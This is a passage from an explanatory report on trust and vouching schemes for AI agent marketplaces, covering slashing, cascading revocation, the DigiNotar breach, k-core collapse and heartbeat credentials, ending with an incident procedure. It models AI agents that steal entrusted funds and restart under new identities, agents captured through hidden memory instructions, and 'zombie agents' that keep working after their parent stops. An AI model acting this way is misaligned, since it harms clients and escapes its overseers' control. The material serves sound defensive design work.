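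A fee can compensate the voucher, much as a premium pays the underwriter in the framework that Fortune describes, but attackers can pay it too. If a quarter of applicants are attackers and the voucher can't tell which ones, it has to charge each applicant at least $10 to cover the expected loss of stakes, so honest newcomers help pay for the losses attackers cause. A voucher that tests applicants well can charge less, so fees reward good judgement as long as newcomers can choose between vouchers.

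Smaller penalties for ordinary mistakes would also help. In *Slashing mechanisms*, Cevallos proposes taking at most 0.1% of a validator's stake for faults that most validators will eventually commit, such as an isolated failure to respond. Since these validators earn between 10% and 20% a year on their stakes, even a 1% penalty costs them weeks of income. The startup Percival Labs, by contrast, proposes that vouchers lose between 25% and 100% of their stakes when a customer they vouched for secretly copies an AI model. Penalties that large might suit a voucher that took a bribe, but they would deter vouchers that test honestly and sometimes miss something.

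A marketplace could tell an isolated mistake from a Sybil attack by looking at how many of a voucher's vouchees fail together. According to eth2book's *Slashing*, Ethereum punishes isolated offences lightly and raises the penalty when it slashes many validators within a short time. Under a similar rule, a voucher with one bad vouchee among twenty would lose little, while one that admitted thirty Sybil identities in a week would lose nearly everything.

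This rule would also be hard on honest vouchers whose vouchees share a model, as G and H did. That gives vouchers a reason to back more varied agents, but it makes cascades worse when they don't. The rule therefore makes a limit on the total at stake even more necessary.

The earlier version of Agent Hypervisor divided blame for a failure in fixed shares, with 50% for the direct cause, 30% for enabling factors and 20% for closeness in time. A voucher would presumably count as an enabling factor. The current description mentions only identifying the responsible agent, so these shares may no longer apply. The evidence field is a better basis for setting a voucher's penalty. A voucher that attached a test with a reproducible result deserves a smaller penalty than one that never ran a test.

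### Misbehaving to ruin a sponsor

Attackers can also exploit slashing. Someone who wants to harm A can create a throwaway agent, persuade A to sponsor it and then make it misbehave. In the example above, two such agents were enough to remove A and everyone below it. The attacker loses two identities with little reputation, while A loses standing that may have taken months to build.

Restaking services face a similar danger. Symbiotic advises its users to share stake only with networks they trust, because a malicious network can slash the shared stake and leave the other networks without security.

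One defence is to make the vouchee post its own stake. If A risks $40 and the vouchee risks $10, a malicious vouchee can destroy $4 of A's money for every $1 it loses. Equal stakes reduce that ratio to 1, which makes sabotage more expensive but also shuts out honest newcomers who have no money. Letting newcomers build up their stakes from their first earnings would ease this problem, provided their early jobs are small.

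False accusations would cost an attacker even less than real misbehaviour, so the marketplace must choose carefully who receives the slashed money. Percival Labs would give part of it to whoever reports the offence, which encourages people to look for fraud but also to invent it. In Sharma's contracts, a separate fund covers a successful challenger's documented costs. Any of the bond left after compensation and other claims goes by default to a destination that is not a party to the contract. Sharma chose this default because a buyer who gained from a dispute would have a reason to manufacture one.

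The offence also needs a clear definition. Ethereum slashes validators only for breaking specific rules. Agent Hypervisor's "intent violation" is much vaguer, and sample code for the earlier version triggers slashing when an agent's output drifts too far from what it declared. A harmless model update might look like drift. It would be fairer to slash only for offences that an outsider can verify from signed records, such as spending above a limit, and to send everything else to a human reviewer.

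### Escaping punishment with a new identity

A penalty on reputation works only if the offender needs that reputation afterwards. Gatta, Naviglio and Tarantelli (2026), in *Tempting the Agent*, model an AI agent that can either keep serving its clients honestly or steal some of what they have entrusted to it and start again. Leaving out the chance of escaping detection, the agent gains by stealing if:

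amount stolen > value of old identity − value of new identity + cost of restarting + stake lost

Suppose the agent makes an honest profit of $50 a month, and a replacement would earn nothing for six months before catching up. If the agent takes the $1,000 its clients have entrusted to it, starting again costs it $300 and it comes out $700 ahead, so only a stake of more than $700 would deter it. If it could rebuild its reputation in a week, it would lose only about $12, and the stake would have to be nearly $1,000. Open registries may be close to this second case, since Xiong and colleagues found that inflating a score in them costs almost nothing.

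A better reputation doesn't always make an agent safer. It raises the value of staying honest, but it also attracts more business, so there is more to steal. Gatta and colleagues therefore tie the stake to how much activity the agent handles. They also warn that a larger stake makes honest work more expensive and can affect how much effort the agent puts into it.

A reputation's level is distinct from its maturity, meaning how much evidence supports it. If clients give more weight to a long record than to a high score, a new identity takes longer to become useful, and the old one is worth more. This also delays honest newcomers, the problem vouching was supposed to solve. A sponsor can shorten the wait for a newcomer, but also for an offender with a new name, so the sponsor's own stake has to replace the deterrence lost by shortening the wait.

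Money is a better stake than reputation here because an offender who abandons an identity can't take locked money along. In Microsoft's scheme, an agent that falls to Ring 3 can return under a new identifier and start in Ring 3 again, losing only its old score. That loss is a more serious threat to a sponsor at 0.92, which would have much more to rebuild. Tying each agent to an owner whose legal identity the operator has checked would do more to stop offenders from starting over, since the operator could also refuse the owner's next agent. But an open marketplace may not be able to check every owner.

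Even a monetary stake fails if the voucher can withdraw it before anyone discovers the fraud. Under Sharma's draft, a seller gets its bond back only after the challenge period has closed and every subcontract below the seller's own contract is final. A vouching scheme could similarly hold B's stake while C relies on B's vouch, and for some time afterward to allow for late discoveries. The one-hour challenge period in Sharma's sample contract may be enough for a data-processing job that a verifier can rerun, but it would be far too short for an attacker like Jia Tan, whose backdoor remained undetected for a month after its release.

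## Withdrawing trust without cutting off honest agents

Suppose the operator of the 155-agent marketplace learns that an attacker has captured A, one of the five agents the operator had checked itself. A has 30 agents below it, five of which it vouched for directly. If the operator removes only A, any false identities among the 30 stay in, but removing all 31 also expels the honest agents.

Whether it costs less to remove an agent or keep it depends on how likely it is to be false. If a false identity would steal $20 and an honest agent would lose $5 of business by being removed, the operator should remove any agent with more than a 20% chance of being false, because 5 / (20 + 5) = 0.2. That chance is much lower for an agent that A admitted two years ago than for one it admitted last night, so treating all 30 the same way will be wrong for some of them.

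### Cascading revocation

*An Authorization Mechanism for a Relational Database System* (Griffiths and Wade, 1976) describes how to remove everything that depends on a withdrawn permission. The method was written for System R, an IBM research database whose users could let others read or change a table and pass that permission on. Revoking a grant should leave the database as if the grant had never happened. These grants are between people, but they form a graph with the same shape as a graph of vouches.

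It isn't enough to check whether an agent has another vouch, because two agents may hold vouches only from each other. Griffiths and Wade therefore give every grant a timestamp. Applied to vouches that carry the right to vouch onward, their algorithm for withdrawing A's vouch for B is:

1. Delete A's vouch for B.
2. Find the earliest vouch that B still holds. If there is none, use the current time.
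3. Delete every vouch that B gave before that time, since B had no right to give it without A.
4. Repeat the process for each agent that has just lost a vouch from B.

Say A vouched for B on day 15, B vouched for C on day 25, and F vouched for B on day 30. Without A's vouch, B had no standing on day 25, so C loses B's vouch. If F had vouched for B on day 20, C would keep it.

The timestamps also break up rings of agents that vouch for each other. Suppose A vouched for B on day 5, B for C on day 10, C for B on day 15, and B for D on day 20. If A withdraws its vouch, B has only C's vouch from day 15. B's vouch for D survives at first because B made it after that date. But B vouched for C before day 15, so the algorithm deletes that vouch. C then has no standing, so the algorithm deletes C's vouch for B and finally B's vouch for D.

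When a user repeats a grant, System R keeps only the earlier date, which would hurt honest agents in a vouching scheme. In the first example, B could renew its vouch for C on day 40, with F's support, and C would still lose its place because the record would show only day 25. The scheme should therefore store each renewal as a new vouch.

If B itself is the captured agent, the operator has to withdraw every vouch for B. If the operator withdraws only A's vouch, B's own vouches may remain valid because F still vouches for B.

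### Keeping the vouchees

Bertino, Samarati and Jajodia (1997), in *An Extended Authorization Model for Relational Databases*, objected that cascades can be very disruptive. When an employee changes jobs, withdrawing their old permissions also deletes every permission they gave to colleagues. They propose non-cascading revocation, in which the revoker takes over those grants. If the root withdrew its vouch for A this way, it would vouch directly for A's five vouchees, and the 25 agents below them would keep their existing vouches.

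That works well when an owner retires an honest agent, but it would be reckless after an attacker captures one, because the root would be endorsing vouches that the attacker may have signed.

Negative authorisation, their other proposal, is more useful in an emergency. It blocks a user's permissions without deleting them, and lifting the block restores them. A blocked user can't grant anything new, but their earlier grants remain in force unless someone blocks the recipients too. An operator could suspend A this way within seconds and then decide, one at a time, what to do about the agents it vouched for.

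### Revoking from the date of the compromise

If the operator knows when the attacker took over A, it can keep the vouches A signed before that date and cancel the rest. This is the fairest method in principle, but the date of the takeover and the date of each signature are both hard to get.

A timestamp inside a signed record is only the signer's claim, as Pidlisnyi notes in the Agent Passport System draft, so a thief with agent A's key can date a new vouch to last year. When the result depends on whether a signature came before or after a key's retirement, the draft requires outside evidence, such as a public log. Without that evidence, the verifier must treat the key's authority as indeterminate.

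Logs can't show when an agent was captured. Hidden instructions may sit in its memory for weeks before it acts on them, and an attacker like Jia Tan was dishonest from the start. Suppose A vouched for one agent in January, one in March and one in May, and was captured some time between February and April. The January vouch is sound, the May vouch is not, and the March vouch could be either. If A could have been captured at any time since it joined, dating the revocation spares none of the agents it vouched for.

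### DigiNotar

DigiNotar, a Dutch certificate authority, collapsed after a break-in because nobody could establish what the attacker had signed. The company issued both ordinary website certificates and government-accredited ones, according to Fox-IT's *Interim Report* on the break-in. The compromise began on 17 June 2011 and DigiNotar noticed it two days later, according to Fox-IT's timeline as summarised in *Operation Black Tulip* (l33tdawg, 2011). *DigiNotar hack details revealed by Dutch government* (2012) reports that the intruder issued the first rogue certificate on 10 July. The public found out on 29 August, 73 days after the break-in, when a false Google certificate turned up in Iran.

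Investigators found 531 fraudulent certificates. The attacker used the one for Google to intercept traffic from 298,140 internet addresses. *Operation Black Tulip*, by ENISA, the European Union's cybersecurity agency, criticises DigiNotar for not immediately reporting the attack to its customers or the authorities.

Revoking the 531 certificates would not have been enough. SecurityWeek reports that the attacker had controlled all eight of DigiNotar's certificate servers and had tampered with the logs. CCDCOE's *DigiNotar (2011)* explains that the tampering made it impossible to establish how many false certificates existed. Microsoft, Google and Mozilla therefore stopped trusting any DigiNotar certificates, including those of honest customers. One of the compromised servers produced certificates for Dutch government services, which the breach disrupted, as IEEE Spectrum's *DigiNotar Certificate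 Authority Breach Crashes e-Government in the Netherlands* reported. DigiNotar went bankrupt in September.

IEEE Spectrum also cites a Computerworld report that the compromise might have dated back to May 2009, and the company's own records could no longer show whether it did. If the browser makers had tried to keep trusting certificates issued before 17 June, they could not have been sure those certificates were legitimate.

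DigiNotar certified websites, but a marketplace for AI agents would be in the same position if a voucher kept the only record of its vouches. A directory that logs each vouch on arrival and accepts only logged vouches would at least give the operator a complete list. The operator would still have to work out which vouches the attacker had caused.

### Re-vouching during a grace period

The operator can delay the decision and give A's vouchees time to find another voucher. In the 155-agent tree, only A's five direct vouchees need one, because the 25 agents at depth 3 hold vouches from those five. If the root checks the five and all of them pass, the other 25 have a valid chain again. At two checks a day, this takes three days, compared with fifteen days to check all 30.

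The root should give the five no more onward links than they had before. They are now at depth 1, so with the usual allowance their branches could grow a level deeper and give the next attacker more places to fill.

Other vouchers may be unable to re-vouch for honest agents, because in a full tree each voucher has already used its five places. A scheme that relies on re-vouching therefore needs reserve places that only the operator can release, and only during an incident.

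False identities are still in the system during the grace period. Every agent given the grace period, honest or not, should therefore lose the right to vouch immediately and be limited to small, reversible jobs. The period also needs a firm end, or an attacker could wait for the operator to lose interest.

### What a spare vouch is worth

An agent that already holds a second vouch may not need a grace period. Suppose an agent needs one vouch to keep its place, and each vouch has an independent 10% chance of being withdrawn. An agent with one vouch has a 10% chance of losing its place, while an agent with two has a 1% chance (0.1²) because both would have to be withdrawn.

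If the scheme requires two vouches and the agent has exactly two, losing either one cuts it off, and the chance of that rises to 1 − 0.9² = 19%. With a third vouch, the chance falls to 3 × 0.1² × 0.9 + 0.1³ = 2.8%.

These figures apply to agents whose vouchers are safe, such as agents at depth 1. Further down, an agent also loses a vouch when its voucher loses its place. The next table assumes several roots, the stated number of vouches for every agent from the level above, and no overlap between the paths of an agent's vouchers.

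| Vouches needed | Vouches held | Chance of losing its place at depth 1 | At depth 2 | At depth 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 10% | 19% | 27% |
| 1 | 2 | 1% | 1.2% | 1.2% |
| 2 | 2 | 19% | 47% | 77% |
| 2 | 3 | 2.8% | 4.3% | 5.2% |

Requiring two vouches makes it harder for attackers to get in, but if honest agents hold only two, three quarters of those at depth 3 could lose their places. A scheme that requires two should therefore urge agents to hold three.

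A spare vouch is this useful only if it is independent of the agent's other vouches. Spare vouches also help attackers, since a false identity with a second vouch will survive the removal of its first voucher.

### When losses spread

In the bottom three rows of the table, losses either level off or climb quickly. Network researchers describe this kind of chain reaction using the k-core, the largest group whose members each have at least k links to others in the group. Repeatedly removing everyone with fewer than k remaining links, until no one else falls short, leaves the k-core.

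In *k-core (bootstrap) percolation on complex networks*, Goltsev, Dorogovtsev and Mendes analysed how random damage affects the k-core of a large random network when k is at least 3. The core shrinks as damage builds up, until at a certain threshold the rest disappears all at once. Members with exactly k links are the most vulnerable, because losing one link removes them. Where such members are linked to one another, removing one causes the others to be removed in turn, and close to the threshold a single removal can eliminate a vast region.

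That analysis treats links as undirected, but vouches have a direction. Pittel and Poole (2016), in *Birth of a giant (k_1,k_2)-core in the random digraph*, prove that directed random networks also have a sharp threshold. If each agent needs two incoming vouches, the core exists only when there are more than 3.351 vouches per agent on average. If each needs three, the average must exceed 5.148. Direction makes matters worse in one respect, because the core can collapse suddenly when agents need only two vouches, whereas in undirected networks this happens only when k is at least 3.

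Their formula also gives the size of the core. Take a large random network with an average of four vouches per agent, in which each agent needs two:

| Vouches withdrawn at random | Agents that still qualify |
|---|---|
| None | 86% |
| 10% | 75% |
| 15% | 64% |
| 17% | None |

An operator watching the first three rows would have little reason to expect the fourth.

Real marketplaces differ from this model, and small ones have no sharp threshold. Pittel and Poole simulated networks of 100 members, with the extra condition that each core member also has an outgoing link. With an average of three links per member, which is below the threshold, 27% of the networks still had a core, and with 3.5 links about 95% did.

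The model also has no roots. *Percolation on complex networks* (2021), a review, notes that members can survive pruning by forming a compact cluster, while a process that starts from seeds must grow outward from them. A ring of false identities could also survive this way under a rule that considers only the number of vouches. A scheme that counts only vouches from agents closer to the root has no rings, and with a maximum depth of 3, the loss of an agent at depth 1 can spread only two levels. The earlier table is a better guide to such a scheme, and the collapse result is more relevant to an open registry that accepts vouches from any member.

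Networks in which a few members have a very large number of links withstand random damage much better, according to *k-core organization of complex networks*, though finite networks are less robust than the theory's infinite ones. But attackers don't choose their targets at random. In the sample of ERC-8004 feedback described earlier, a single reviewer had issued about two thirds of the records. If those had been vouches, removing that voucher would have cancelled them all.

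Regaining trust can also be harder than keeping it. Suppose each agent needs two vouches, B has one from A and one from G, and G has one from F and one from B. Both qualify while both are trusted. If a mistaken suspension removes B, G loses a vouch and is removed too. Neither can then requalify without the other's vouch, so the operator has to restore them together. By contrast, *Heterogeneous-k-core versus Bootstrap Percolation on Complex Networks* (2010) describes clusters whose members are all one link short, so that a single new link reactivates the whole cluster.

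The number of agents with exactly the minimum number of vouchers is therefore worth watching. *Early warning signals for phase transitions in networks* (2026) builds a warning signal for k-core collapse from such members and the clusters they form. More simply, an operator with the full graph can remove each voucher in turn from a copy, apply the scheme's rules and count the agents that lose trusted status. Any voucher whose removal would cut off dozens of agents needs a backup before an incident.

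### Cascades and renewal in the agent drafts

Agent specifications from 2026 mostly use cascades, although they deal with delegated permissions rather than vouches. In Pidlisnyi's draft, revoking a delegation also revokes every delegation below it, and nobody can undo the cascade. Each revoked delegation gets a signed record with a reason code and a reference to the revocation that started the cascade. A final signed record confirms that the cascade is complete. Until it appears, verifiers must assume that some of the branch is still active.

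Sato (2026), in *Multi-Agent Delegation in Sovereign Object Systems*, an individual draft known as MAD, makes the cascade depend on the reason:

| Reason for revocation | What happens to agents below |
|---|---|
| Suspected compromise | All lose their authority at once |
| Scheduled rotation | Nothing |
| Operator's decision | The operator chooses |
| Agent doesn't respond | Those that respond continue while they still have valid authority |

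Only a human can authorise the work to resume after a compromise. A human must also review any job that the revocation interrupted after an irreversible step, such as a payment.

MAD's distinction between reasons for withdrawing trust is worth copying, since a routine key change shouldn't cut anyone off. Its rule for compromise is harsher than a vouching scheme needs. MAD records only one parent for each permission, so an honest agent has no second source that could let it keep the permission.

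Vouch Protocol makes trust lapse by default. Agents must keep renewing their credentials through a regular signal called a heartbeat, and an agent that stops sending it loses its permissions. The project's announcement, quoted in a mailing-list reply by Hameed Mir (2026), describes this as a move from "Trusted until Revoked" to "Untrusted until Renewed". Mir asked what limits the mechanism to AI agents, and nothing obvious does.

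The project lists compromise among the reasons an agent might go silent, but an attacker who has captured an agent will want to keep its heartbeat going. Requiring renewal therefore ends the attack only if someone other than the agent can refuse to renew.

### Delay and offline verifiers

A revocation has no effect on a client that hasn't received it. Deochake (2026), in *Heartbeat-Bound Hierarchical Credentials*, calls agents that keep working after their parent's shutdown "zombie agents" and proposes a way to stop them without contacting a central server. The parent signs a heartbeat every ten seconds, and a child must include a recent one whenever it identifies itself. The verifier needs only a clock and a stored copy of the parent's public key.

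With these settings, a child can keep working for at most about 40 seconds after its parent stops, compared with up to an hour with an ordinary access token. The 30 false identities in the earlier example, which could make 600 requests an hour, could make only about seven in 40 seconds. In Deochake's test, all 49 agents in a four-level hierarchy lost access within the predicted time.

The method has two gaps that matter for vouching. Someone who steals the parent's heartbeat key can keep producing heartbeats, and an offline verifier can't detect this. The method also only works if somebody can shut the parent down. A company can shut down its own agents, but a marketplace operator can't shut down A if another company runs it. The root should therefore issue the heartbeat that keeps A's right to vouch alive, and stop issuing it when it suspects a capture.

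Heartbeats can also cut off honest agents, because a broken connection looks the same as a revocation. Deochake suggests grace periods, heartbeats prepared in advance and several delivery routes, and reports that these measures cut wrongful refusals to 0.01% even under extreme packet loss. But a grace period adds its full length to the time an attacker has. A ten-second heartbeat also seems needlessly short for vouches that last 30 days. Daily renewal might be enough for agents that only answer price enquiries, while payments and the right to vouch might need much more frequent renewal.

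Verifiers also need a rule for missing or stale revocation results. Pidlisnyi's draft classifies these as indeterminate and forbids treating them as valid. It also requires a fresh check when the agent acts, because an approval from five minutes earlier may be out of date.

Clients may also disagree about who is still trusted. In Liu and Yu's prototype, each verifier can revoke a key in its own registry, but the prototype does not notify the others. Liu and Yu also warn that a forged chain can obstruct revocation. If a false identity claims F as its voucher but actually entered through A, removing A's branch will not remove it. This is another reason to require the voucher's signature.

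### False accusations

An attacker can use a cascade to remove 30 competitors without breaking into any of them, if a convincing accusation against A is enough to trigger it. The attacker might forge evidence, or block A's connection until A misses its heartbeats. Under MAD's rules, an agent that fails to acknowledge a revocation signal in time can lose its own authority. The danger increases if penalties also spread along the chain.

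An attacker who has captured A can also cut off honest agents by withdrawing A's genuine vouches. The operator should treat withdrawals signed after the capture with as much suspicion as new vouches, and be ready to reverse them.

Honest mistakes will probably be more common. Suppose an attacker has a 1% chance of capturing each of 30 vouchers in a month, and the operator's monitoring catches 90% of captures but also flags 2% of honest vouchers. On average, the monitoring will raise 0.27 correct alarms a month and 0.59 false ones, so about two thirds of alarms will be false. Starting an irreversible cascade at every alarm would harm honest agents more often than it stopped an attack.

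The power to suspend must therefore be separate from the power to vouch. In Bertino and colleagues' model, any user who can pass on a permission can also block everyone except the table's owner from using it. They suggest giving the right to block only to selected users. In a marketplace, a voucher should be free to withdraw its own vouch, but only the root, or several independent vouchers acting together, should be able to suspend another voucher. A suspension should end after a fixed time, perhaps 48 hours, unless the operator confirms it.

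### An incident procedure

Suppose the operator receives credible evidence against A.

1. Suspend A without deleting anything. Stop renewing its right to vouch, and freeze both its new vouches and its withdrawals.
2. Stop everyone below A from vouching, and limit them to small, reversible jobs. Agents with enough independent vouches from elsewhere can carry on as normal.
3. Send the suspension to every client, and list those that haven't confirmed it. Warn the owners of all affected agents the same day.
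4. Copy the directory's log of A's vouches and withdrawals. Don't rely on A's own records.
5. Confirm the capture or lift the suspension. If the evidence was false, restore everyone together, so that agents that depend on each other can all return.
6. If the capture is real, set the earliest date on which it could have happened, not the date of the first known bad vouch. If nobody can set one, treat all of A's vouches as doubtful.
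7. Remove agents that A admitted after the latest possible date of the capture, unless they have enough independent vouches. Recheck those that do, since the attacker may have fooled another voucher too.
8. Have the root test the remaining direct vouchees, starting with those that have the most agents below them. Give those that pass a new vouch with no more onward links than before.
9. At the end of the grace period, cascade through everything that still lacks a valid chain, and publish a signed record when the cascade is complete.
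10. Let A's owner apply again with a new key, after fixing the cause. A starts without the right to vouch, and the root tests it as it would any newcomer.

The operator should rehearse the procedure on a copy of the graph to find out how many agents each removal would strand and how long the root would take to check them. If the checks would take a month and the grace period lasts a week, the operator needs more spare vouches, more people to do the checks, or fewer agents below each voucher.
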